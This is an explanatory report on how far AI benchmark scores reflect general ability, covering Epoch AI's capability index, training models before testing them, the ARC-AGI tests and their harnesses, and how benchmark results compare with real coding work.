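Even that may be a little too high because of how Epoch AI filled in missing scores. Few models have been tested on every benchmark, so Epoch AI kept those with at least eight scores and estimated each missing score from the five models with the most similar results. These estimates follow the pattern in the rest of the table, which probably makes the data look more orderly than complete results would.

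The second component was much weaker. Epoch AI compared it with the components of random tables of the same shape and found it borderline significant. These were its largest weights:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
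| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Physical reasoning from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding videos | −0.35 |

A model has a high value on this component if, for its general level, it is better at agentic tasks and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch AI therefore named the component "Claudiness".

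The errors in the ECI formula's predictions show a similar pattern. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models did the opposite. The researchers consider this weak evidence that the companies are optimizing for different things.

### Two explanations

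Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce a dominant first component. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can raise only that ability, and doing so makes the model better at everything.

In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving one doesn't improve the others. Customers want models that can do many things, so developers pay for a long list of separate improvements before each release. Scores then rise together because developers worked on all of the abilities.

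AI systems can be narrowly or broadly skilled. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. A few years later, language models that had only learned to predict ordinary web text began to beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

Epoch AI considers Claudiness a small piece of evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Developers' heavy spending on training tasks for particular industries may be stronger evidence, since they would have less reason to buy so many kinds of tasks if training on one kind improved everything. But Epoch AI notes that this training could still generalize very well.

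The answer matters for forecasts because, in the contingent world, models can keep improving in every area only while developers can afford each improvement. It also matters to anyone using a model for a job that no developer has thought of. A higher ECI score means the model will probably do that job better in the deep world, but it means very little in the contingent world.

The truth could easily lie in between, with practice on one task helping somewhat with similar tasks and hardly at all with distant ones.

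### How a shared trend can look like a shared ability

Suppose that skill at chess problems and skill at translation are completely unrelated in language models, so training on one never helps with the other. Developers work on both, and newer models are better at both. For each model, write

$$\text{chess} = T + a, \qquad \text{translation} = T + b,$$

where $T$ is the general level of models at the time and $a$ and $b$ are independent differences between models. If $T$ has a variance of 9 across the models in the table, and $a$ and $b$ each have a variance of 1, the correlation between the two skills is

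$$r = \frac{9}{\sqrt{9+1}\,\sqrt{9+1}} = 0.9.$$

The first principal component of these two scores would capture 95 percent of the variance, even though neither skill affects the other. Among models from a shorter period, where the variance of $T$ falls to 1, the correlation drops to 0.5, and among models released at the same time it is zero.

Similarly, a rich city tends to have better hospitals and better libraries than a poor one, even though knowing how to run a hospital doesn't help someone run a library.

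ECI scores range from below 100, for some models from early 2023, to above 170. Across such a wide range, benchmarks would correlate strongly in either of Epoch AI's two worlds.

The same problem affects one of the best pieces of evidence for the index. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a set success rate, measured by how long they take people. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used about 60 percent of the models METR had tested to fit a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon. On the remaining models, capability explained 85 percent of the variation, compared with a median of 62 percent for single benchmarks. But capability and time horizons have both grown steadily for years, so they would agree well even if different kinds of progress caused the growth.

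Release dates can't explain everything, though. OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, the two smaller versions, on the same day. In Epoch AI's data, at the medium reasoning setting, they scored 87, 78 and 74 percent on a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition. They finished in the same order on the much harder FrontierMath, with 25, 19 and 7 percent. Size is the obvious explanation, since a larger model can learn more of what its developer teaches it. This example covers only two mathematics tests, but it shows how models of the same age can also differ in a way that raises several scores together.

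### What happens when every model gets the same practice

Differences in preparation can change which model does better from one benchmark to another. If one developer has trained its model on medical questions and another hasn't, the two models will rank differently on a medical benchmark than on a general one, even if both models are equally good at learning.

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) gave every model the same training for each benchmark before testing it, to remove such differences. Two of them also worked on the earlier study in which equal practice nearly erased newer models' lead over older ones.

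They used 61 models from six families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Pythia, GPT-2 and Yi), ranging from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The 24 benchmarks covered language understanding, common sense, question answering, science, mathematics and medicine. For each combination of model and benchmark, they trained a copy of the model on up to 50,000 of the benchmark's training examples and then tested it on separate items. They tried three training settings each time and kept the version that did best on a validation set, for a total of 1,464 trained models.

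To measure how well two benchmarks agree, the team used Kendall's $\tau$. For every pair of models, one checks whether both benchmarks put the same model ahead:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A $\tau$ of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they agree no more often than by chance. With 61 models, there are 1,830 pairs to compare.

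| | Models as released | After equal training |
|---|---|---|
| Average $\tau$ between two benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Pairs of models in the same order (ignoring ties) | 76% | 88% |
| $\tau$ between the two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Variance captured by the first component | 70% | 86% |
| The same, for Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

After equal training, two benchmarks typically disagreed on half as many pairs of models. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, had one of the largest improvements, with its average agreement with the other benchmarks rising from 0.23 to 0.74.

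To check whether the practice itself had made the models more alike, the team measured how well the models, before the practice, predicted text from 2025, which was too recent to be in their training data. For base models, rankings on this test agreed well with benchmark rankings after the practice, with an average $\tau$ of 0.78, so much of the order already existed before the practice. For assistant models the figure was only 0.51, which the team attributes to the way assistant training affects text prediction.

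Zhang and colleagues measured what they call a model's potential, as opposed to its performance as released. Potential matters to a company that plans to train the model further. For someone who uses the model as released, the ordinary scores are the relevant ones, even though they conflict, because they measure its current skill.

The study partly supports both explanations. Among these models, a single factor seems to determine how good a model can become at almost any of the tasks, which resembles the deep world. The factor also rises with the computing power used in the original training. But the models needed practice on each task to show their potential, and their scores before practice depended partly on what their developers had taught them, as in the contingent world.

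High potential is also not the same as general reasoning, since the team prepared every model for every benchmark.

The wide range of model sizes probably makes the common factor look stronger than it would among close competitors. The largest model had 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, so we would expect it to be better at nearly everything. That difference in size can have the same effect as the trend $T$ in the chess example. The benchmarks were also mostly multiple-choice questions about text, without images or long agent tasks. Nobody has shown that the scores of the leading models of 2026 would rise together as consistently on image tasks or long agent tasks.

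### Tasks that developers probably didn't train for

A better way to distinguish the deep world from the contingent world is to test models on tasks that no developer has paid to improve. Scores on these tasks should rise with other scores in the deep world but stay flat in the contingent world. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes several attempts to find such tasks.

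One benchmark is a set of puzzles, similar to chess puzzles, from a game that Epoch AI doesn't name. Models have improved at them, although it seems unlikely that any developer trained a model on that game. This counts against the strictest version of the contingent explanation, in which a model improves only at what it has practised. It doesn't show that the improvement came from one general ability, since the models may have practised many other games and puzzles that require the same kind of planning.

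MirrorCode, in which a model has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code, provides similar evidence. Models do nearly as well in programming languages that are rare in training data as in common ones, so they can't be relying only on memorised code in the language they are using. But programming languages have a lot in common, and a person who knows three can usually learn a fourth in a few weeks. The result is good evidence that programming skill transfers between languages, but it provides little evidence about whether a better programmer will also be better at something like giving legal advice.

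Epoch AI also tests models on the card game Slay the Spire and its 2026 sequel, which models know less about. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6 Astra won 17 percent of its runs in the original and 35 percent in the sequel. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, Mantell and Stewart conclude that the top models' success at the original didn't come only from knowing the game. The model's skill carries over to the new game but remains far below that of top human players, who win about 95 percent of runs at the sequel's hardest setting.

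Models look less flexible on EBR-bench, where they play a long strategic board game repeatedly and can learn from earlier games. They play reasonably well from the start, but so far they have improved little or not at all.

This weakness is important because we would expect a bright person to get better at a board game after playing it several times. But it isn't strong evidence for the contingent world. A single ability could drive all the benchmark scores without including the ability to learn from experience during use. Most benchmarks give a model no chance to learn from one task to the next, so even a perfect common factor across them wouldn't show whether the model can learn this way.

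Epoch AI has suggested finding an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether its scores follow the general factor. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they don't know what is unusual for it. The well-known unusual tests may also be a biased selection, because benchmarks on which the best models do badly tend to attract attention.

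An experiment could avoid the first difficulty by training a model on one kind of task and testing it on very different ones before and after. Surge AI ran an experiment of this kind, in which training on 1,700 coding tasks raised scores on six benchmarks, but all six tested computer work. If similar training also helped a model read clocks or understand other people's beliefs, that would be much better evidence for the deep world than any correlation.

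Together, these results make both extreme versions hard to believe. Skills transfer to new games and rare programming languages, yet Claude and GPT models have kept different strengths. We don't yet know how far skills transfer, particularly to work whose results a program can't check.

### Why a strong common factor leaves room for large gaps

Correlation measures whether the same models are ahead on two tasks. It doesn't measure whether any of them is equally good at both. Here are three imaginary models, with scores in standard deviations above or below the human average:

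| Model | Mathematics | Clock reading |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −4 |
| B | +2 | −3 |
| C | +3 | −2 |

The correlation between the two tasks is 1, and a single factor accounts for all the differences between the models. Yet relative to people, each model is five standard deviations better at mathematics than at reading clocks. A weakness that all models share doesn't affect the correlation. A measure like the jaggedness index detects it because it compares each model with people instead of with other models.

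Principal component analysis can also miss a weakness that shows up on only one benchmark. A component is large only if it affects several benchmarks or varies a lot, so a weakness on a single test tends to end up among the small components that look like noise. A collection of one clock-reading test and forty other benchmarks would have a strong first component whether or not models could tell the time.

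The common factor also leaves much of the variation between models unexplained. If it accounts for half the variance in a benchmark's scores, the standard deviation of what remains is $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 71 percent, of the original. Knowing a model's general level therefore reduces the typical error in predicting its score on that benchmark by only about 29 percent.

In Epoch AI's data, three models from early 2025 had almost the same ECI score, about 136. On the mock AIME, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning scored 22 percent, GPT-4.1 scored 38 percent, and a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained on its R1 model's answers scored 51 percent. Their overall scores would not have helped anyone choose among them for mathematics.

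Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering on the same scale as its general index. Lee reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics, a record at the time, but 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower than GPT-6 Astra on the general index but higher in software engineering, at 167. The 6-point difference between GPT-6 Astra's two scores equals about five months of progress by the leading models, at a rate of 14 points a year.

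## What happened to the ARC-AGI tests, which were built to resist preparation?

Outsiders usually struggle to tell how much of a benchmark score comes from preparation, because they can't see what a model practised. The AI researcher François Chollet tried to avoid this problem by designing a test that nobody could usefully prepare for, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence (ARC-AGI). It now has three versions, ARC-AGI-1, 2 and 3, and the best models score above 95 percent on each. Preparation probably helped on the first two. On the third, some models at first scored far too low, partly because the harness kept erasing their reasoning.

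### Having a skill and acquiring one

In a 2019 paper, Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not how skilled it already is. By that definition, the programming student in Ilya Sutskever's comparison who practised for 100 hours would be more intelligent than the one who practised for 10,000, even if they did equally well in a contest.

The distinction matters for language models because they may have been trained on almost any task. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet describes older models as stores of millions of small programs, from which the model fetches and applies the one that fits a prompt. With the right training data, such a model can become very good at any task, but it can't pick up a new skill on the spot, a weakness that a test of familiar skills wouldn't reveal.

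ARC-AGI is meant to reveal general reasoning. People write the puzzles. Each one follows a different rule, and the solver sees only a few examples of it. The puzzles require no language or facts about the world, only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as the idea of an object, simple geometry and counting. Children typically have this knowledge by age four.

### A grid puzzle

Here is a small invented puzzle in the format of the first two versions:

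```
Example 1                   Example 2
3 3 3 0      3 3 3 0        0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0
3 0 3 0  ->  3 6 3 0        3 0 3 0  ->  3 0 3 0
3 3 3 0      3 3 3 0        3 3 3 0      3 3 3 0

Test
0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
3 3 3 3 0 3 0 3
3 0 0 3 0 3 0 3  ->  ?
3 3 3 3 0 3 3 3
```

In the first example, the 3s form a closed ring and the space inside it becomes a 6. In the second, the ring is open at the top and nothing changes. The rule is to fill closed spaces with 6s. In the test grid, the two 0s inside the left-hand shape become 6s, while the right-hand shape doesn't change because it is open at the top.

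The solver gets two attempts to produce the whole output grid. Real puzzles usually have about three examples, with grids of up to 30 rows and 30 columns. People see coloured squares, with green for 3 and magenta for 6, whereas models get the digits.

Nobody can memorise the answer to a puzzle they have never seen, but someone who has solved a thousand similar ones will soon think to check whether a shape is closed.

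### From o3 to the end of the grid puzzles

ARC-AGI-1 stayed difficult for language models for years. GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020, and GPT-4o scored only 5 percent in 2024. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, announced results for a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

| Puzzles | 6 samples per puzzle | 1,024 samples per puzzle |
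|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| 400 public | 82.8% | 91.5% |
| Cost per semi-private puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |

ARC Prize doesn't publish the semi-private puzzles, but it has to send them to developers' servers to test their models, so they could leak. It also has a fully private set for its competitions. In the cheaper run, o3 scored 7 points higher on the public puzzles than on the semi-private ones. This isn't evidence that it had memorised public answers, because there are only 100 semi-private puzzles, so the gap could be due to chance, and ARC Prize considers the public puzzles easier.

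OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained this version of o3 on 75 percent of the public training puzzles. Those puzzles are meant for training, but ARC Prize had no version without this training for comparison, so it couldn't measure how much the practice had helped. The scores are good evidence that o3 could work out rules it hadn't met before, in a format it had practised. At the higher setting, o3 cost about 900 times as much per puzzle as the roughly $5 ARC Prize had paid people. Chollet called o3 a genuine breakthrough but not AGI, partly because it still failed some puzzles that people find very easy.

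ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same format but harder puzzles, which take people about five minutes each, compared with 30 seconds in the first version. Chollet had expected o3 to score below 30 percent on it. In the 2025 competition, which ran until November, the best entry solved 24 percent of the private puzzles. Chollet and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro solved 31 percent at $0.81 per puzzle, and 54 percent at $31 per puzzle with a harness from the startup Poetiq that made it repeatedly improve its answers. Poetiq reached 75 percent with GPT-5.2 that December, but on the public puzzles, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

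Scores rose the rest of the way in less than a year. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5 at 89.2 percent in June 2026 and GPT-6.2 at 95.8 percent in November. On ARC-AGI-1, many models share the top score of 98.5 percent.

Small teams have nearly caught up. ARC Prize runs its competition without internet access, so entrants can't use GPT or Claude through their developers' servers. Entrants must also publish their methods. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams scored above 85 percent on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in the 4 December results. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25 percent, a score also reported in EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

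A competition score measures a system that people built for these puzzles. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one that scored 87.22 percent on the competition's public leaderboard, which is separate from the private one that decides the prizes. Several copies of an open Chinese model separately write and test programs that transform the grids, and another step inspects and revises their solutions. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices rather than one decisive component. Such a system shows what an open model can do on limited hardware with skilled engineering, but it is weaker evidence of what the model can do without that preparation.

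### The colour codes

While testing Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 3 that reasons at length, ARC Prize found this in the model's reasoning: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." The prompt contained only grids of digits and didn't mention ARC-AGI or any colours.

A solver who had never seen the test could tell that 3 and 6 were different but not that they stood for green and magenta. Someone who knew which ten colours ARC-AGI uses, but not their numbers, would have a 1 in 90 chance of guessing both correctly. Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC-AGI material is well represented in the model's training data, and it is hard to think of another explanation.

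That doesn't mean the hidden puzzles had leaked, because the public puzzles use the same colours and ARC Prize publishes them for training. The quotation comes from a single model, but Chollet and colleagues think other leading reasoning models are also overfitted to the first two versions. They can't tell whether developers did this deliberately.

### How practice can raise a hidden score

A developer can prepare a model for a private test without seeing any of it, as long as the hidden puzzles closely resemble the public ones. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how:

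1. A model writes new puzzles in the style of the public ones.
2. The model tries to solve them.
3. A program checks the answers.
4. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, then starts again.

The loop can produce millions of puzzles, enough for many of the hidden puzzles to closely resemble one of them. A model that has practised on thousands of puzzles about closed and open shapes only has to recognise that idea in the two examples above, rather than discover it from them. This resembles soft contamination, in which a model learns how to solve a test item from training data that don't include the item, except that here the developer can manufacture the data.

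Practice puzzles help. NVARC, the team that won the 2025 competition with 24 percent, relied heavily on artificial ones. Chollet and colleagues report that a network with only 7 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of a small language model, scored 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2. In the 2026 competition, according to Faisal, a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Networks this small can't do much besides grid puzzles, so a moderate score on these tests doesn't require broad ability, though nobody has shown the same for scores above 90 percent.

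Chollet and colleagues write that they "cannot precisely quantify" how much this kind of overfitting helps the leading models. To see why, let $c$ be the share of hidden puzzles that resemble ones the model has practised, and let $p_f$ and $p_n$ be its success rates on familiar and new kinds of puzzle. Then

$$\text{score} = c\,p_f + (1-c)\,p_n.$$

If nine in ten puzzles on a test were familiar to a model, it could score 89.5 percent by solving 95 percent of the familiar puzzles and only 40 percent of the new ones. A model that had never practised but could solve 89.5 percent of new puzzles would get the same score. The second model would be much better at acquiring skills, but ARC Prize sees only the total score. Telling the two cases apart would require retraining the same model without any ARC-like material, which only its developer could do.

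ARC Prize checks for leaks by comparing scores on public and semi-private puzzles. If the gap narrows, the semi-private puzzles may have leaked. This check can't detect practice on artificial puzzles, which should raise both scores. Similarly, training on rewritten murder mysteries helped Spiesberger and colleagues' models equally with seen and unseen mysteries. The gap also has to narrow as both scores approach 100 percent, even without a leak.

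### A game without instructions

ARC Prize responded by changing the format. ARC-AGI-3, which it launched on 25 March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. It has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones. The designers made the hidden games different from the public ones so that practice on the public games would help less. They also compared the games with each other. Two games were probably too alike if one program could play both and was less than half as long as two separate programs.

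The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The player has to discover what the keys do, which object it controls and how to win.

In the game tu93, the player moves through a maze-like space with guards and moving patrols. GPT-6 Astra once played it with a harness that let it write and run code, and its programs give an idea of what the game demands. The model first wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then added one for the rules of combat and another to predict where the patrols would go. A fourth compared its predictions with what happened. Each game's first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

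A model can't get a good score by trying everything, because the scoring counts actions. For each level, ARC Prize takes the people who finished it on their first attempt at the game and uses their median number of actions as the baseline, $h$. A model that finishes the level in $a$ actions gets

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

of the credit, with a small capped bonus if it beats the baseline. If people need 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets 25 percent and one that takes 50 gets 4 percent. The official test stops a model once it has used five times the baseline. Thinking is free, since only moves in the game count.

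Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the score and the last is worth five fifteenths. A model that finishes all five but needs twice as many actions as people gets 25 percent, while one that matches people on the first four and fails the fifth gets 67 percent. A model can therefore solve every game and still score low because it used too many actions.

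At the launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best semi-private score, 0.50 percent, and the other three models that ARC Prize listed scored between 0.10 and 0.40 percent. A model could average half a percent on five-level games by matching people on the first level of one game in 13 and finishing no other levels.

ARC Prize (2026) announced the test with the easily misread line "Humans score 100%". Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game if at least two of them finished it. So some people can solve each game, but many others fail. OpenAI later estimated from the official logs that the average tester would have scored 48 percent on the public games.

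### Why the official harness was so bare

Before the launch, ARC Prize had hired researchers to build harnesses around existing models. The researchers worked with three of the public games, then tested their harnesses on the whole public set. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent on a variant of the game TR87 without a harness and 97.1 percent with one from Duke University, but it scored 0 percent on BP35 with or without the harness.

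*ARC-AGI-3* draws two conclusions. The first is that the model could evidently read the grids and send moves, since it played TR87 very well with help. That conclusion is sound. The second is that a harness people design for the benchmark mostly measures their cleverness, because its gains on familiar games don't carry over to unfamiliar ones. The example supports this less well, since TR87 wasn't one of the three games the researchers had worked with, so the harness had worked on one new game and failed on another.

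ARC Prize tested every model through the same minimal harness, without tools. Each model was told in the prompt that it was playing a game, that it should win, and that its reply would carry over to the next turn. The aim was to be fair to all developers and to show what a model could do without special help.

### What GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't remember

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on the semi-private games. OpenAI found this puzzling because the same model had solved an old open problem in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what the company found when it examined the model's attempts.

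GPT-5.6 Sol generates private reasoning before each reply, and the official harness discarded this reasoning after every move. The model still had access to its past moves and the short notes it had written with them, but not to the plans and guesses behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time.

The harness also dropped the oldest part of the history once it passed 175,000 characters. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history can hold at most about 42 frames. People take about 50 actions to finish one level of a public game. By the end of such a level, a model could have lost the frames in which it learned what the keys did.

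OpenAI reran the public games with two changes to the settings. The system kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and it summarised the record instead of cutting it off when it grew too long. The score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, with about a sixth as many output tokens. The model was the same, so at least 25 points of its original shortfall on these games came from the settings.

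OpenAI uses these settings in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, and it trains its models to work with them. It didn't design them specifically for ARC-AGI-3. The 38.3 percent score is therefore more relevant to how GPT-5.6 Sol performs in those products. But OpenAI had an obvious interest in a better result, and the new score covers only the public games.

The last point affects the comparison with Claude Opus 5, which had just scored 30.2 percent on the semi-private games in ARC Prize's official test. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this directly with GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3 percent on the public games. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse on the semi-private games than on the public ones. If the new settings multiplied its semi-private score by the same factor as its public score, it would reach only about 22 percent. That is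 a rough guess, but it shows that the published figures can't establish which model was better.

It is also unclear which set is generally harder. The ARC Prize Foundation's April paper describes the public games as materially easier, but ARC Prize's later testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. It is therefore safer not to estimate a score on one set from the other.

Chollet's response to OpenAI was fairly conciliatory. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that any customer can use and that the developer didn't create for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies' models run with different settings, but finds it acceptable if the settings and the cost are clearly reported.

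### One model at 62.7 and 99.9 percent

ARC Prize has since begun reporting results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is minimal, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for preserving reasoning and summarising long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives one model's semi-private scores with both harnesses, at six levels of reasoning effort.

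| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The score depends heavily on effort with the Standard harness but hardly changes with the Provider Adapter, where even the model with reasoning switched off gets almost everything right. The memory also cut the cost of the maximum-effort run from about $26,000 to $17,000, presumably because the model didn't have to keep working out the same things.

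With the Standard harness, the model did twice as well with no reasoning as with low reasoning effort. Without private reasoning, the model may do its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, it may have done that thinking in private and lost it after each move. ARC Prize doesn't test this explanation, but it would fit what OpenAI found with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Later models show the same split. The table combines semi-private scores from ARC Prize with Standard scores that Faisal reports for the last three models. ARC Prize's results page doesn't label its harnesses, but the 97.7 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 evidently comes from the Provider Adapter.

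| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The choice of harness can change which model ranks first. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the Standard harness and loses by about 2 with the Provider Adapter. But a better harness can't explain the whole rise since March, because the best score with the Standard harness also went from 0.5 to 81.2 percent in under eight months.

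ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. It is useful to know whether a model can decide what to write down. But the Provider Adapter seems to give a fairer comparison with people, because the human testers could remember what they had just been thinking. ARC Prize's policy is to give people and models the same test conditions as far as possible. Letting the model write code, as in tu93, goes beyond equal conditions, since the people had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

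### Adaptation or familiarity?

The best evidence that GPT-6 Astra learned the games is how few actions it needed. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games. Instead, leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have understood how a game works.

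The model's notes also read as if it was learning rules. In one game, it recorded the length of each movable part and the position of its control, then listed the order in which to extend and shorten the parts. But that game is public, so the model may have seen it in training.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much the model had practised on these games or similar ones. Three of the 25 public games had been available since July 2025 and the rest since March 2026, which was long enough for developers to generate similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* excludes specially prepared systems, but ARC Prize can't inspect a general model's training data. Such practice is less useful when the hidden games differ from the public ones, because developers have to guess what the hidden games contain. It can still help, because all the games share the same grid, the same few controls and the same need to experiment.

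Two models on ARC Prize's results page scored about the same on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but very differently on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 72.44 percent on ARC-AGI-3, while Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 percent and 2.55 percent. Different harnesses might explain some of the gap on ARC-AGI-3. But a model can be good at finding rules in grids without being able to explore an unfamiliar game, so a high ARC-AGI-2 score is evidence that a model can solve new puzzles in that format, and not of much else.

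GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9 percent supports the broader claim that a model with a working memory can learn the rules and goals of small unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical successful player. These games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike much of life. Learning one also takes a different kind of memory from improving over many matches, and models have hardly improved that way on EBR-bench, a board-game test.

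Whether this is human-level efficiency depends on the measure. The model is more efficient in moves, but it cost about $340 per semi-private game, whereas ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Nobody has the figures for a comparison that counts everything the model read and practised before its first move.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent with its reasoning erased after every move. The score applies only to the model under that condition, and it would have been a mistake to conclude from it that the model couldn't learn a game.

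ARC Prize doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, and it had announced in advance that a full score wouldn't be proof. Chollet's criterion, proposed in 2024, is that AGI will have arrived when it is no longer possible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Creating such tasks was still possible in March 2026, but they don't stay hard for as long as they used to. Models took about five years to pass 85 percent on ARC-AGI-1, less than 15 months on ARC-AGI-2, and just over five months on ARC-AGI-3. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027, with tasks that require a solver to come up with new ideas instead of working out existing rules.

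## Do benchmark gains show up in real work and in new discoveries?

The ARC-AGI-3 games come without instructions, but each has a fixed goal and a program that detects a win, both of which much paid work lacks. Studies of such work find that models have improved a lot but succeed far less often than their benchmark scores suggest. But in mathematics and theoretical computer science, AI systems have solved problems that experts had failed to solve for decades, which is the strongest evidence that high scores reflect more than recall.

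### How a benchmark task differs from a job

A typical benchmark item might give a model a spreadsheet of sales and ask which month had the highest revenue. The item contains everything the model needs, and a program can check the answer. An employee is more likely to hear "Can you look into why sales dipped in spring?" The employee has to find out which spreadsheet is current, remember that the company closed a shop in March, notice that someone entered April's figures twice, and decide without an answer key when the answer is good enough.

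In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give two reasons, besides training for the test, why benchmark scores overstate models' practical usefulness. Benchmark designers often aim to show progress over earlier models rather than to compare models with people, and they tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade.

Mistakes also cost more at work. Most benchmarks give a wrong answer zero points, the same as no answer. Suppose a correct report is worth \$100 to a company, and a wrong one that nobody notices costs it \$1,000. A model that gets 90 percent of reports right loses the company an average of \$10 per report:

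$$0.9 \times 100 - 0.1 \times 1000 = -10.$$

If an employee checks each report for \$30 and catches every mistake, the company gains \$60 per report instead. The model is therefore useful as an assistant but harmful on its own, even though its score hasn't changed. This may help explain why people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task, according to Epoch AI's polling.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

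To pass SWE-bench Verified, a bug fix only has to pass tests. In a real project, maintainers read each proposed change and decide whether to merge it into the project. METR (2026) investigated how often maintainers would merge fixes that had passed the tests. According to The Decoder, four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written contributions. These came from agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.

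Maintainers sometimes disagree even about good human work, so the researchers included human-written fixes as a baseline and didn't tell the maintainers which ones they were, according to LeadDev. If maintainers accepted 70 percent of the human fixes and 35 percent of an agent's, for example, the agent's adjusted rate would be 35/70, or 50 percent.

After this adjustment, METR estimated that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written fixes that had passed the tests. The share they would merge was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. Some of the rejected code was only badly written, but some broke other parts of the program or failed to solve the problem, even though it had passed the tests.

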